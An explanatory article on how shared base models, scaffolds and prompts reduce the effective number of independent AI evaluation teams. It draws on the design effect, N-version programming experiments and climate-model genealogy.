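# Effective number of independent teams when evaluators share scaffolds, prompts and base models

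## Why the number of teams can overstate the evidence

The effective number of independent teams is the number of unconnected teams whose results would carry as much information as those of a larger group whose members share models, software or methods. It is particularly useful in testing AI models, where ten teams may attempt the same tasks with the same underlying model and much of the same surrounding code. The nominal number, written n, is the count of teams. The effective number is usually smaller and depends on the purpose. Matching the precision of the group's average score may take a different number of independent teams than covering as many tasks or reaching as high a best score.

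Petrov and Volkov (2025), in *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation*, describe elicitation as "the art of extracting maximum task-specific performance from AIs". Teams do this through prompts, tools, repeated sampling, further training or better software. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, defines the term a little more widely, since an evaluator may want to measure typical performance instead of the upper limit. For questions about danger, the upper limit is usually what matters, and a single low score is weak evidence about it because the fault may lie with the attempt. Petrov and Volkov argue that relying on one team may be insufficient, since later teams have sometimes drawn far higher scores from models than the first published tests reported. This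 is a reason to use many teams, but how much the extra teams add depends on what they have in common.

### Base models, scaffolds and the solve matrix

Every team starts with a trained language model, called the base model. It adds a scaffold, also called a harness or agent framework, which is the software that runs the model in a loop, gives it tools and submits its answers. Guo, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, treat an AI agent as this pair and divide the scaffold's work into six jobs. The scaffold controls what the model observes, manages the text the model has in view, runs the control loop, carries out actions, stores intermediate results and checks the output. A team can do any of these jobs well or badly without changing the model.

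Teams also choose a prompting recipe, a reusable way of presenting a task to the model. Few-shot prompting includes worked examples in the request. Chain-of-thought prompting has the model write out its reasoning before the answer, and self-consistency samples several answers and keeps the most common one.

A solve matrix has one row per team and one column per task, with a 1 where the team solved the task and a 0 where it did not. In the invented example below, all four teams use the same base model. Teams A, B and C run it in the same open-source scaffold, while Team D wrote its own.

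| Team | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Task 5 | Task 6 | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| D | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 |

Real matrices are much larger. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026) uses one with 19 agents and the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, a public benchmark of real software issues from open-source Python projects. The agents are built from only eight frameworks and 14 language models, so some of them must share a framework.

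### Two inferences from many teams

When several teams report similar results, people tend to conclude that the average score is precise and that, because so many teams have tried, little ability remains undiscovered. *Judgement in the Age of Jev* (2026) describes the same habit in organisations, which often treat agreement among evaluators as corroboration even though shared training data, prompts or systematic errors make that agreement weaker evidence.

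Take the average. The four teams solved 13 tasks between them, or 3.25 each, and a reader might treat that as an estimate of what a competent team typically gets from this model. Each team's score departs from the typical figure for reasons of its own, such as a bug or a lucky choice of prompt. If those reasons are unconnected, some push scores up and others push them down, and much of the error cancels. Now suppose that the scaffold of Teams A, B and C cuts off long error messages, and that this is why all three missed Task 5. The same error then enters the average three times, always in the same direction. If the three teams repaired the fault and solved the task, their own average would rise from 3.33 to 4.33. A hundred more teams with the unrepaired scaffold would not have hinted at the difference; their average would only have settled more firmly on the lower figure. (A formula from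 survey statistics, the design effect, puts a number on this loss of precision.)

In that case, the average is still a decent estimate of the results users of that one scaffold get. It becomes misleading when someone reads it as a fact about the model.

The claim that little remains unfound is best judged by the union, the set of tasks that at least one team solved. Teams A, B and C together solved Tasks 1 to 4, but all three failed at Task 5. Suppose that the model can do Task 5 and that each team has an even chance of finding the way. If the teams are independent, all three will fail one time in eight. If a single feature of their shared scaffold determines the result for all three, they will all fail half the time, and their three failures are no stronger evidence that the task is beyond the model than one team's failure would be.

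Team D, which used its own scaffold, did solve Task 5. It solved three tasks in total, no more than Team A, and would look mediocre on a leaderboard, but it raised the number of tasks solved by at least one team from four to five. Team B also solved three tasks, but Team A had solved all of them too. Task 6 remains unsolved after attempts by four teams, which used only two scaffolds between them.

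There is some evidence that real scaffolds behave like this. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026), a statistical analysis of agent benchmarks, finds that changing the scaffold can alter which tasks get solved without improving the overall score. It estimates an 84% probability that task-by-task variation is larger between scaffolds than between models, which is suggestive but not conclusive. The effect differs greatly by benchmark. On a reliability scale where a high value means that different scaffolds rank the same models similarly, the estimate was 0.85 for CORE-Bench Hard and 0.15 for OnlineMind2Web, though the uncertainty range for the lower figure is from almost zero to 0.58. Sharing a scaffold therefore probably loses little information on some sets of tasks and a great deal on others.

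Matching results do not by themselves prove that teams share components, because any two competent teams will solve the easy tasks and fail the hopeless ones. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) counts 285 tasks on SWE-bench Verified that all of the top ten entries solved and 51 that none did. Some of that agreement would exist even if the ten teams had worked independently. Measuring dependence therefore requires estimating how much independent teams would agree.

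### How teams come to share

The most obvious link between teams is a shared base model. In *Dissecting the SWE-Bench Leaderboards*, Martinez and Franch (2026) traced the origins of every entry up to July 2025. In their figures, 46 of the 99 entries on the Verified leaderboard used one of Anthropic's Claude models, alone or with other models. They could find no information about the model for another 18. The 46 used several versions of Claude, so they did not all have the same base model. Counting entries by model name can also miss links between them. For example, SWE-agent-LM-32B is based on Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, but its developers trained it further on records of Claude 3.7 Sonnet at work.

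Whether a common base model is a problem depends on the evaluator's question, which a solve matrix does not record. If the evaluator wants to know what one particular model can do, every team has to use that model, and if they all fail a task because the model cannot do it, that is a true finding. If the question is what AI systems in general can do, or how hard a benchmark is, then many teams using the same model have still tested only one model.

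Teams can also build on the same open-source framework. Two individual developers submitted entries named SIMA and Aegis to SWE-bench Lite, a smaller leaderboard with 300 tasks. Martinez and Franch report that both entries were built on a framework called Moatless. SIMA's developer tried 13 ways of organising groups of agents, modelled on the hierarchies of large technology companies. These designs did vary, but they all used Moatless.

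Professional evaluators share frameworks too. The UK's AI Security Institute released its testing toolkit, Inspect, in May 2024. According to the institute's *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook*, the evaluation group Apollo Research now builds all its new evaluations on Inspect, and another group, METR, has built its own platform on it. If all three bodies reported on the same model, their reports would come from separate staffs using a common toolkit. Their results would be less dependent on each other than if they shared a scaffold, because each body can still write its own agent in Inspect. But a fault in how Inspect queries models or handles errors could affect all three reports.

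Teams can adopt the same published technique without sharing code. In ReAct, for example, the model writes a thought, takes an action, reads the result and repeats. SWE-agent, an early and influential entry from Princeton University, uses this method, as do the agents in CodeR, another entry, and one of the workflows in Moatless. If a kind of bug is hard for agents that work one step at a time, all of these systems may fail on it, even if their code is separate.

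Teams are more closely connected when one copies from another's earlier entry. Agentless is a fixed pipeline that locates a bug, writes a repair and tests it. A later team replaced the bug-locating part of Agentless-1.5 with its own method, OrcaLoca, and kept the stages that repair the code, validate the patches and select one. The combination solved 41% of SWE-bench Lite, compared with 40.67% for Agentless-1.5, a difference of one task in 300. We would need the rows of the solve matrix, not just the two scores, to tell whether the systems solved nearly the same tasks or whether the combination gained some and lost others.

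Teams that share no code or ideas can still face the same budgets and rules. ARC Prize runs puzzle competitions for AI systems on Kaggle, a platform for data-science contests, and its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* notes that these entries run under strict limits on computing power. A method that needs more than the limit will be missing from all of these entries, but its absence is not evidence that it would have failed.

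Outsiders can count the teams but mostly have to infer the links between them. SWE-bench does not require entrants to disclose how they got their results, and Liu and colleagues found a single usable model label on only 61 of 134 Verified submissions.

### When a narrow spread looks like a ceiling

The main danger is that an observer will mistake similar scores for evidence that the teams have reached the limit of what the model can do. Teams that share components get similar results because those components decide much of the outcome. Their scores would be just as close if they had all run into the same obstacle in their own software. The spread between teams measures how much their approaches differ in effect, not how far the best of them falls short of the best possible approach. The more the teams copy from one another, the closer their scores become, and the observer grows more confident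 even though there is less evidence.

The top thirty SWE-bench Verified entries that Liu and colleagues examined lie within 8.8 percentage points of each other. Yet Claude 3.5 Sonnet, used in nine different scaffolds on that benchmark, solved between 168 and 317 of the 500 tasks, a range of 29.8 points. Some of that range reflects differences in the teams' effort rather than their scaffolds. Copying is also not the only reason the top scores are close, since any list limited to its leaders will have a narrow spread. Even so, the 8.8-point spread does not show how much a change of scaffold can matter.

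A clearer case is ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize's benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games. Here the scaffold was shared by models from different developers rather than by teams, because the leaderboard ran every model in one official harness. On one game, no leading model had got past the first level, which looked like a limit on what the models could do. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels when the company ran it in a different harness, one that kept the model's earlier reasoning and condensed long histories. OpenAI had an interest in a higher score and chose which game to show, but ARC Prize has since measured a similar gap itself. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that this newer model scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with one that preserves its reasoning between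 requests. Extra spending does not explain the gap, since the higher-scoring run cost $19,000 and the other $26,000. A common harness is a reasonable way to compare models on equal terms, but running many models in one harness was closer to a single attempt at finding the limit of what they can do than to many.

Teams have good reasons to share scaffolds and prompts. They copy what works, and a team that wrote everything from scratch to stay independent would mostly add its own bugs. The International Network recommends established frameworks such as Inspect because they reduce such errors and make results easier to reproduce. Apollo Research gave up its in-house framework after a three-month trial of Inspect, and its *Apollo is adopting Inspect* argues that the benefits compound as more developers join. A group of teams may even have converged because it found the best method there is, in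 which case the ceiling on its scores is real, but the clustered scores would look the same if the ceiling came only from what the teams share.

An attempt that does not depend on the common parts would help to tell the two apart. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* advises anyone evaluating the underlying model to run it in several scaffolds and report how much the conclusions change. By the same reasoning, a new team with an unusual scaffold may be more useful to the group than another team using the popular one, even if it finishes lower on the leaderboard.

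## Separately written programs that failed on the same inputs

Software engineers met the same problem in the 1980s and measured it under controlled conditions. Designers of aircraft and railways wanted software that would keep working despite a mistake in it. Running three copies of one program does not help, because they all contain the same mistake. In N-version programming, a technique from the late 1970s, several teams separately write a program from one specification. The versions run in parallel on the same inputs, and a voting program outputs the majority's answer. By the mid-1980s, the Airbus A310 used a pair of separately written programs to control its slats and flaps. Interest in the technique has revived because language models have made extra versions cheap, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026).

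Separately written programs were appealing because, if they failed independently, their failure probabilities could be multiplied. Salako and Strigini (2013), in *When does 'Diversity' in Development Reduce Common Failures?*, give the example of three versions that each fail on one input in a hundred. If the failures are independent, all three fail together on one input in a million. Engineers can establish the first figure with a modest amount of testing, but demonstrating the second directly would take an enormous amount. This reduction in testing depends entirely on independence, which people mostly took for granted because they thought teams that never spoke to each other would make unrelated mistakes.

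### Twenty-seven versions and a million inputs

Knight and Leveson (1986) reported the first careful test in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students in graduate and final-year computing classes wrote 27 versions of a program, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine. The program reads simulated radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile. Knight and Leveson had rewritten the specification to address ambiguities found in an earlier experiment. The students were told not to discuss the work with each other, but they could consult any textbook. If a student's question revealed a general flaw in the specification, everyone received the answer.

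Each version had to pass 200 random test cases to enter the experiment. The researchers drew a new set for each version, because a common set would have filtered the same faults out of every program. They then ran all 27 versions on one million random inputs and compared the results with those of a 28th program, which had already been through several million tests. Each version produced 241 yes-or-no results per input, and it failed if any of them differed from the 28th program's or if it crashed. The researchers counted a coincident failure when two or more versions failed on the same input, whether or not they gave the same wrong answer.

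Six of the programs never failed, the worst was correct on 99% of inputs, and the average failure rate was about 0.07%. But two or more programs failed on the same input in 1,255 cases, and eight programs failed in two of those cases.

Knight and Leveson estimated how often two or more versions would fail on the same input if their failures were independent. They used each version's observed failure rate to calculate the chance that no version would fail on a given input and the chance that exactly one would. Subtracting both from 1 gives the chance that two or more would fail, which is about 127 inputs in a million, a tenth of the actual count. Their test statistic, the gap between the observed and expected counts divided by the standard deviation, was 100.51. A value of 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence at the 99% level.

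Some pairs of programs shared far more failures than the total suggests. Version 8, written at Virginia, failed on 323 inputs. Version 20, written at Irvine, failed on all of them, so it would have been useless as a backup for Version 8. Chance alone would have produced less than one shared failure on average.

Across all 351 pairs, the published counts work out at about 13 joint failures per million inputs, compared with about 700 failures for a single version and less than one joint failure under independence. A second version therefore helped, but much less than independence would predict. The correlation between failures is only about 0.02, which would barely affect the precision of an average over three versions. It still makes joint failure more than twenty times as common as under independence, because independent versions would so rarely fail together.

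### The same mistakes, and different ones

Knight and Leveson found 45 faults in the programs, and about half of them involved two or more versions. For example, the program had to check whether three points lie on a straight line. More than one programmer tested for an angle of zero and forgot that an angle of 180 degrees also means a straight line. The fault caused 231 failures in one version and 37 in another, and the first version also failed on all 37 of those inputs.

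Programs with the same mistake did not always fail on the same inputs. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is harmless in exact arithmetic but gives wrong results when precision is limited. This caused between 71 and 206 failures in each of their versions, but the failures coincided on only eight inputs. Conversely, faults in apparently unrelated parts of two programs made both fail on the same input. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) followed this up in *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* with a model of how faults that are not identical can cause coincident failures. *Software reliability experiments data analysis and investigation*, a study of 20 other redundant programs, also traced coincident failures to both related and unrelated errors. Looking for common parts in two teams' code is therefore a poor substitute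 for comparing which tasks they solved.

In the preliminary analysis, every common fault involved versions from both universities, which counts against a shared classroom as the cause. The program by the most experienced real-time programmer, who had worked at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, shared several faults with the others. Knight and Leveson asked the programmers which parts of the problem had given them the most trouble, and the answers were surprisingly similar.

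### The dispute over the experiment

The result drew several years of criticism, nearly all of it from Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading proponent of N-version programming, and three of his former students. They argued that the Virginia and Irvine students had followed no proper development method, that 200 acceptance tests were far too few, and that the problem was too small to allow much diversity. They also claimed a different result from their own study at UCLA, in which two-person teams had spent twelve weeks writing flight-control software in six programming languages. Of the 82 faults the teams removed before acceptance, only one pair was identical.

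Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* (1990), answered that this was the wrong thing to count. Independence is a property of failures, and they could find no sign that the UCLA group had tested for it. The 200 cases, they said, were a screening step for programs the students had already tested, and the programs' low failure rates compared well with anything the critics had published. (In one earlier UCLA experiment the average version failed on 27% of inputs, though Knight and Leveson conceded that those inputs may have been chosen to be hard.) They also said that the complaint about diversity applied to the UCLA experiment, whose specification ran to 64 pages because it prescribed algorithms and intermediate values, which left the programmers fewer ways to differ.

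Knight and Leveson's reply is one side's account of a bad-tempered argument, and its best evidence comes from a separate experiment. A NASA-led group that included one of the critics, John Kelly, tested 20 versions, written at four universities using a development method close to UCLA's, on 921,000 inputs. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* reached the same conclusion as Knight and Leveson's experiment, by their account. That makes it hard to blame the original result on careless students, although both experiments used small programs and university programmers.

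Knight and Leveson rejected independence for only one application and never said that extra versions were useless, although their critics thought they had claimed more. In their data, groups of three versions had an average failure rate of 0.004%, compared with 0.07% for single versions. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) add in *Modelling software design diversity* that reliability varied widely around these averages, and some groups of three were considerably less reliable than some single programs.

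### Why unconnected teams agree

In January 1985, six months before the experiment's first results appeared, Eckhardt and Lee (1985) showed in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* that programs can fail together, even if their programmers have no influence on each other, because some inputs are harder than others. They wrote about failures, but the argument works equally well for teams solving tasks.

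Let θ be the probability that a team solves a particular task, and let θ vary from task to task. Suppose that two teams are independent on each task, so that once we know which task it is, one team's result tells us nothing more about the other's. The chance that both solve it is then θ × θ, or θ². To get the chance that both solve a task drawn at random, we average θ² over all the tasks. The average of a square always equals the square of the average plus the variance, so

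P(both solve) = E[θ²] = E[θ]² + Var(θ),

where E means the average over tasks and Var the variance. The term E[θ]² is what we would get by multiplying the two teams' overall success rates. Var(θ) is the error in doing so, and it can never be negative. It is zero only if every task is equally hard, which Eckhardt and Lee thought unlikely in most applications.

Take a benchmark on which half the tasks have θ = 0.9 and the other half θ = 0.1. On average, two teams both solve 0.9² = 0.81 of the easy tasks and 0.1² = 0.01 of the hard ones, or 0.41 of all tasks. Each team solves half the tasks on average, so multiplying their overall rates would give only 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The difference, 0.16, is the variance of θ. Dividing it by the variance of a single team's results, scored 0 or 1, gives the correlation between teams, 0.16/(0.5 × 0.5) = 0.64.

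That is a high correlation for two unconnected teams. It arises because a task that one team has solved is probably an easy one. If Team A has solved a task, Team B's chance of solving it rises from 0.5 to 0.82. The size of this effect depends on how widely difficulty varies. Eckhardt and Lee give an example with probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6, where the joint probability is 0.26 instead of 0.25.

The same arithmetic applies to the claim that little remains undiscovered after many teams have tried. If ten teams each solve half of all tasks, multiplying their overall failure rates predicts that all ten will fail about one task in a thousand. On the 0.9/0.1 benchmark, they will leave about 17% of tasks unsolved, even though a new team would have a one-in-ten chance of solving each of those. The teams' attempts are independent, but multiplying the overall failure rates wrongly assumes that every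 task has the average success rate.

Eckhardt and Lee also came close to calculating an effective number. They assumed a pattern of difficulty they considered reasonable, in which no programmer would fail on about 99% of inputs and up to a tenth would fail on the hardest. Getting the chance of a wrong majority below one in a billion would then take 17 versions, while the independence formula gives five, so for that purpose 17 versions are worth five independent ones. The figure depends on majority voting and on the assumed pattern, for which they had no data. If most programmers would get an input wrong, adding versions makes a wrong majority on that input more likely, whereas adding a team can never shrink the union of the teams' findings.

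### Making the teams work differently

In Eckhardt and Lee's model, every team finds the same tasks hard. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, dropped that assumption. If a manager makes two teams use different methods, such as different programming languages or testing procedures, each method has its own pattern of difficulty. Write θA and θB for the probabilities that teams using methods A and B solve a given task. Then

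P(both solve) = E[θA] × E[θB] + Cov(θA, θB).

The covariance, Cov, is positive if the two methods tend to succeed on the same tasks and negative if one tends to succeed where the other fails. A method's covariance with itself is the variance from before.

Suppose method A has the 0.9/0.1 pattern and method B the reverse, so that each is good at the half of the benchmark where the other is bad. The chance that both solve any given task is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. The covariance is −0.16 and the correlation is −0.64.

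| Pair of teams | Both solve | At least one solves |
|---|---|---|
| Both use method A | 0.41 | 0.59 |
| Every task equally hard | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| One uses A, the other B | 0.09 | 0.91 |

Each team in the table solves half the tasks on average, yet the pair with different methods together solves far more tasks than the pair with the same method. It even solves more than two independent teams would on equally hard tasks, so two teams can have an effective number above two for coverage. Littlewood and Miller also proved that, in larger groups where one success is enough and the methods are otherwise equally good, it is best to spread the teams over the methods as evenly as possible. With five teams and three methods, for example, a 2-2-1 split is better than 3-1-1.

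Negative correlation is possible in theory but hard to find in practice. Littlewood and colleagues report that Littlewood and Miller found a positive correlation in the Knight and Leveson data, and a negative one in another, rather contrived experiment. Still, two methods rarely have exactly the same pattern of difficulty, so using both should usually reduce the overlap. The second method must also be reasonably good. If method B solved only 10% of the tasks that suit A and 15% of the rest, a mixed pair would cover 57% of the benchmark, slightly less than two teams using A.

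### Shared training and shared code

The students in the 1986 experiment shared a specification, a programming language and much of their education, but almost no code. The only shared code was a small routine for comparing numbers to limited precision, which Knight and Leveson gave to everyone so that rounding differences would not look like failures. This limited precision contributed to one of the shared faults by helping to turn the cosine shortcut into an error. The experiment gives no estimate of how much dependence shared code adds. AI teams that run the same scaffold share much more than these students did.

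Sharing a component can tie teams together even on a single task, which Eckhardt and Lee's model rules out. On the 0.9/0.1 benchmark, if a common scaffold decided the result for both teams every time, they would solve the same tasks and fail the same tasks, and the correlation would be 1. Two teams with nothing in common would already show 0.64, so only the part above that would point to the scaffold. (Null models that include task difficulty try to subtract the rest.)

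Salako and Strigini extended the theory to teams that are not isolated and found that complete isolation is not always best. Correcting the specification for everyone removes one cause of common faults, but it may spread one person's view of the problem to all the teams. Contact can make each program less likely to fail while making the remaining failures more likely to coincide. Boeing decided against separately written software for its 777 partly because isolating the teams would have restricted the communication between software and system engineers that helps catch mistakes in the requirements.

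In Eckhardt and Lee's model, an input's difficulty is the proportion of some population of programmers who would fail on it. If everyone in that population took the same geometry course and the course skipped a case, the inputs that need that case will count as difficult. The 1986 experiment cannot separate what is hard for anyone from what these students had not learned. Similarly, if every AI team uses the same base model, a task that the model handles badly will look difficult, and subtracting difficulty will also remove the effect of the shared model.

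## Corrections for correlated teams

If we know how strongly the teams' results are correlated, we can use a formula from survey statistics to calculate how much precision their average has lost. Pollsters often interview several people in the same village to save travel. Neighbours tend to give similar answers, so a hundred interviews in ten villages give a less precise average than a hundred interviews scattered across the country. Leslie Kish called the size of this loss the design effect in his 1965 textbook *Survey Sampling*. It is the variance of the average divided by the variance it would have if all the answers were independent.

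### The design effect

Suppose that n teams each report a score, that every score has variance σ² around the value we want to learn, and that every pair of scores has correlation ρ. The variance of a sum is the sum of all the variances and covariances. There are n variances of σ² and n(n − 1) covariances of ρσ², counting each pair once in each order. An average is the sum divided by n, so we divide the variance by n²:

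Var(average) = [nσ² + n(n − 1)ρσ²] / n² = (σ²/n) × [1 + (n − 1)ρ].

Independent teams would give σ²/n, so the design effect is 1 + (n − 1)ρ. To find the effective number for the average, we ask how many independent teams would give the same variance. The answer is

effective number = n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ].

*Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026) derives the same result for yes-or-no votes. The variance of a single vote is p(1 − p), where p is the chance of a yes, and it cancels as σ² does here.

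| Correlation ρ | 10 teams | 100 teams | Limit, 1/ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.2 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

However many teams take part, the effective number for the average never exceeds 1/ρ when ρ is positive. To see why, split each team's error into a part C that all the teams share and a part E that is the team's own. The shared part has variance ρσ² and each team's own part has variance (1 − ρ)σ². The variance of the average is then

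ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/n.

Adding teams shrinks the second term, because the teams' individual errors cancel out, but does not change the first. In the earlier example of a scaffold that cuts off long error messages, the damage from the cut-off is part of C.

Someone who only wants to know what results users of that scaffold typically get would not count the cut-off as an error. The same ten teams can therefore have a high ρ for a question about the model and a ρ near zero for a question about the scaffold.

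Even a small correlation can greatly reduce the effective sample size when groups are large. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the formula to test prompts instead of teams, since benchmark authors often write many variations on one template. If the prompts come in groups of 25 with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, the design effect is 3.4, and a thousand prompts are equivalent to about 290 independent ones.

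The formula also assumes that every team's score is equally reliable. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) points out that it gives a true ratio of variances for the raw errors only when their variances are equal. Suppose two teams have uncorrelated errors with standard deviations of 2 and 6 points. The formula gives an effective number of two, but the plain average of their scores has an error variance of (4 + 36)/4 = 10, compared with 4 for the better team alone, so using only the better team's score would be better than averaging the two.

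### Why the spread between teams is not enough

In practice, analysts don't know σ² and estimate it from how much the teams' scores differ. If the teams are correlated, this estimate is too low, so dividing it by the effective number of teams instead of n corrects only part of the error.

If ten teams average 60% on a benchmark and their scores have a standard deviation of 4 points, an analyst who treats them as independent would report a standard error of 4/√10, or 1.3 points. If the correlation is 0.5, the effective number of teams is 1.8, and using it gives 4/√1.8, or 3.0 points. That is still too small because the 4-point standard deviation leaves out the shared error C. C moves all ten scores by the same amount, so it cancels when we subtract the average from each score. The remaining spread comes only from the teams' own errors, so its variance is σ²(1 − ρ) instead of σ².

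The variance of the average is therefore larger than the first analyst's estimate by the factor

[1 + (n − 1)ρ] / (1 − ρ).

For ten teams with a correlation of 0.5, the variance estimate is too low by a factor of 5.5/0.5 = 11. The standard error is therefore too low by a factor of √11, about 3.3, and its corrected value is 4.2 points.

| Calculation | Standard error | Range of two standard errors |
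|---|---|---|
| Teams treated as independent | 1.3 points | 57.5% to 62.5% |
| Effective number only | 3.0 points | 54.1% to 65.9% |
| Effective number and corrected spread | 4.2 points | 51.6% to 68.4% |

The factor climbs quickly with the correlation. For ten teams it is 3.5 when ρ is 0.2 and 41 when ρ is 0.8.

The ten scores alone are not enough to choose a correction, because independent teams with a σ of 4 points would produce the same spread as teams with a correlation ρ of 0.5 and a σ of 5.7 points. We need to estimate ρ from other data, such as which tasks each team solved.

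Pollsters usually visit many villages, so they can estimate how much neighbours have in common from the differences between village averages. If the teams use several scaffolds, we can group them by scaffold and compare the group averages in the same way. But an error common to every group, such as one from a shared base model, shifts all the averages together, so comparing them won't reveal it.

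### Families of teams

Teams that use the same scaffold will usually be more alike than teams that do not. Suppose that twelve teams fall into three scaffold families of four, with a correlation of 0.7 between teams in the same family and 0.2 between teams in different families. Each team has three relatives and eight non-relatives, so, counting every pair in both orders, there are 36 correlations of 0.7 and 96 of 0.2. The effective number for a plain average is n² divided by the sum of all the correlations, including each team's correlation of 1 with itself:

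12² / (12 + 36 × 0.7 + 96 × 0.2) = 144/56.4 = 2.55.

(We get the same answer by putting the average correlation over all pairs, 0.34, into Kish's formula. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) uses that shortcut for a panel of AI judges.)

If we kept only one team from each family, the effective number would be 3/(1 + 2 × 0.2) = 2.14, so the other nine teams together add only 0.41. Adding more teams to the three families could never raise the effective number above 2.73, but five teams with five different scaffolds would reach 2.78.

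| Teams in each family | Nominal number | Effective number for a plain average |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 3 | 2.14 |
| 2, 1, 1 | 4 | 2.16 |
| 3, 1, 1 | 5 | 2.08 |
| 10, 1, 1 | 12 | 1.73 |
| 4, 4, 4 | 12 | 2.55 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 5 | 2.78 |

Adding teams can make the average worse. If one family has ten teams and the other two have one each, the effective number is 1.73, lower than with one team from each family. A second team from the largest family helps very slightly, because it cancels some of the first team's own error. From the third team on, each addition does more harm than good, because the family's shared error takes up a growing part of the average. If the family kept growing, the effective number would fall towards 1/0.7, or 1.43, which is the limit for that family alone.

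The values 0.7 and 0.2 are invented, and real families may be less distinct. *SynthAVE* (2026) measured 0.53 within families and 0.34 between them for 21 configurations of AI judges.

### Weighting the teams

The effective number drops to 1.73 because a plain average weights all twelve scores equally, and ten of them come from the popular family. Better weights would give a higher effective number for the same twelve scores.

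The optimal weights minimize the variance of the average. If R is the matrix of correlations between the teams and all teams have equal variance, each team's weight is proportional to the sum of its row in the inverse of R, and the effective number is the sum of all entries in that inverse. In the 10-1-1 case, the ten related teams get 4.3% of the weight each, 43% in total, and the two lone teams get 28.5% each. The effective number rises to 2.34. Adding a team can never lower the effective number under optimal weighting, because the new team can be given zero weight.

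A simpler rule is to give each family one vote and divide it equally among its members. In the same example, each family then has a third of the weight and the effective number is 2.29, close to the optimum. The rule requires us to know which teams belong to the same family, but not how strongly they are correlated.

That is a considerable advantage, because twelve teams have 66 pairwise correlations to estimate, and errors in the estimates carry over into the optimal weights. The optimal weights can also be negative. If the two teams with standard deviations of 2 and 6 points had a correlation of 0.5, the weights would be 107% for the more precise team and −7% for the noisier one. The negative weight makes sense if the correlation is right, because a high score from the noisier team suggests that the shared error has pushed both scores up. If the correlation is actually zero, the noisier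 team should have a weight of +10%.

Weighting changes the reported score as well as its precision. If the ten related teams all scored 60% and the two lone teams scored 40% and 50%, the plain average would be 57.5%, but weighting each family equally would give 50%.

### Climate models that share code

Climate scientists have faced the same problem. Their projections of warming draw on the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP), an archive of simulations from research centres around the world. The centres often borrow each other's code, and some submit several versions of one model, yet for a long time the standard summary was a plain average.

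Pennell and Reichler (2010), in *On the Number of Effective Climate Models*, asked how many effectively independent models the archive contained. They compared 24 models' simulations of the late twentieth century with observations of 35 quantities, such as rainfall and surface temperature, and mapped each model's errors. The average correlation between two models' error maps was roughly 0.2 to 0.6, depending on the quantity. By Kish's formula, 24 models at those correlations would be equivalent to between 1.6 and 4.3 independent ones.

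Pennell and Reichler preferred to remove the error the models shared and analyze what remained. One method then gave about 9 effective models and another about 7.5. With the shared error left in, the second method gave between 3 and 4. Their estimates for single quantities ranged from about 3 to about 15, so testing only one quantity could have given a very different result.

These numbers are useful for judging how varied the models are, but they do not measure the precision of an average. The method that produced 7.5 counts distinct patterns of error, and is equivalent to Kish's formula with the average squared correlation in place of ρ. Squaring removes the sign, so two models with exactly opposite errors count as one pattern, even though averaging them would cancel the errors. We should therefore not divide a variance by the result.

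Pennell and Reichler estimated by extrapolation that adding a 25th model would raise the effective number by only 1% to 1.5%, compared with 4.2% if the models were independent. They also found nine pairs of models with clearly related errors, and the models in each pair came from the same centre or shared code. But when they dropped six models that belonged to such pairs, the effective number rose by less than 10%. Removing obvious copies is therefore only a partial remedy, because most of the overlap must have come from similarities across the whole group. They suggest that similar resolutions, numerical methods and approximations may be responsible.

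Masson and Knutti (2011), in *Climate model genealogy*, looked for families of climate models by grouping them by their simulated patterns of temperature or rainfall, without looking at the code. Models from the same institution came out close together, as did models with versions of the same atmospheric component and successive versions of one model. This method works when the code is secret, but two models may also produce similar results because both are right.

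Kuma, Bender and Jönsson (2022), in *Climate model code genealogy and its relation to climate feedbacks and sensitivity*, traced the code ancestry of 167 models and sorted them into 14 families, or 12 in the version Kuma (2023) published later. Three families supplied about 70% of the model runs in CMIP6, the latest round of the archive they studied, up from 52% for the three largest families in the previous round. The most widely copied models had public or widely licensed code. One family with public code had 28 members, while models with private code were rarely copied outside their own centres.

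Kuma and colleagues then tried several weighting rules. Under a plain average, the models in CMIP6 predicted 0.47°C more warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide than the models in the previous round. When they gave each founding model equal weight and divided that weight among its descendants, branch by branch, the difference fell to 0.06°C. Much of the apparent increase may therefore have come from more runs from certain model families. Both rounds could still be wrong even if they agree. The same weights also widened the gap between the rounds in the extra heat trapped when carbon dioxide doubles.

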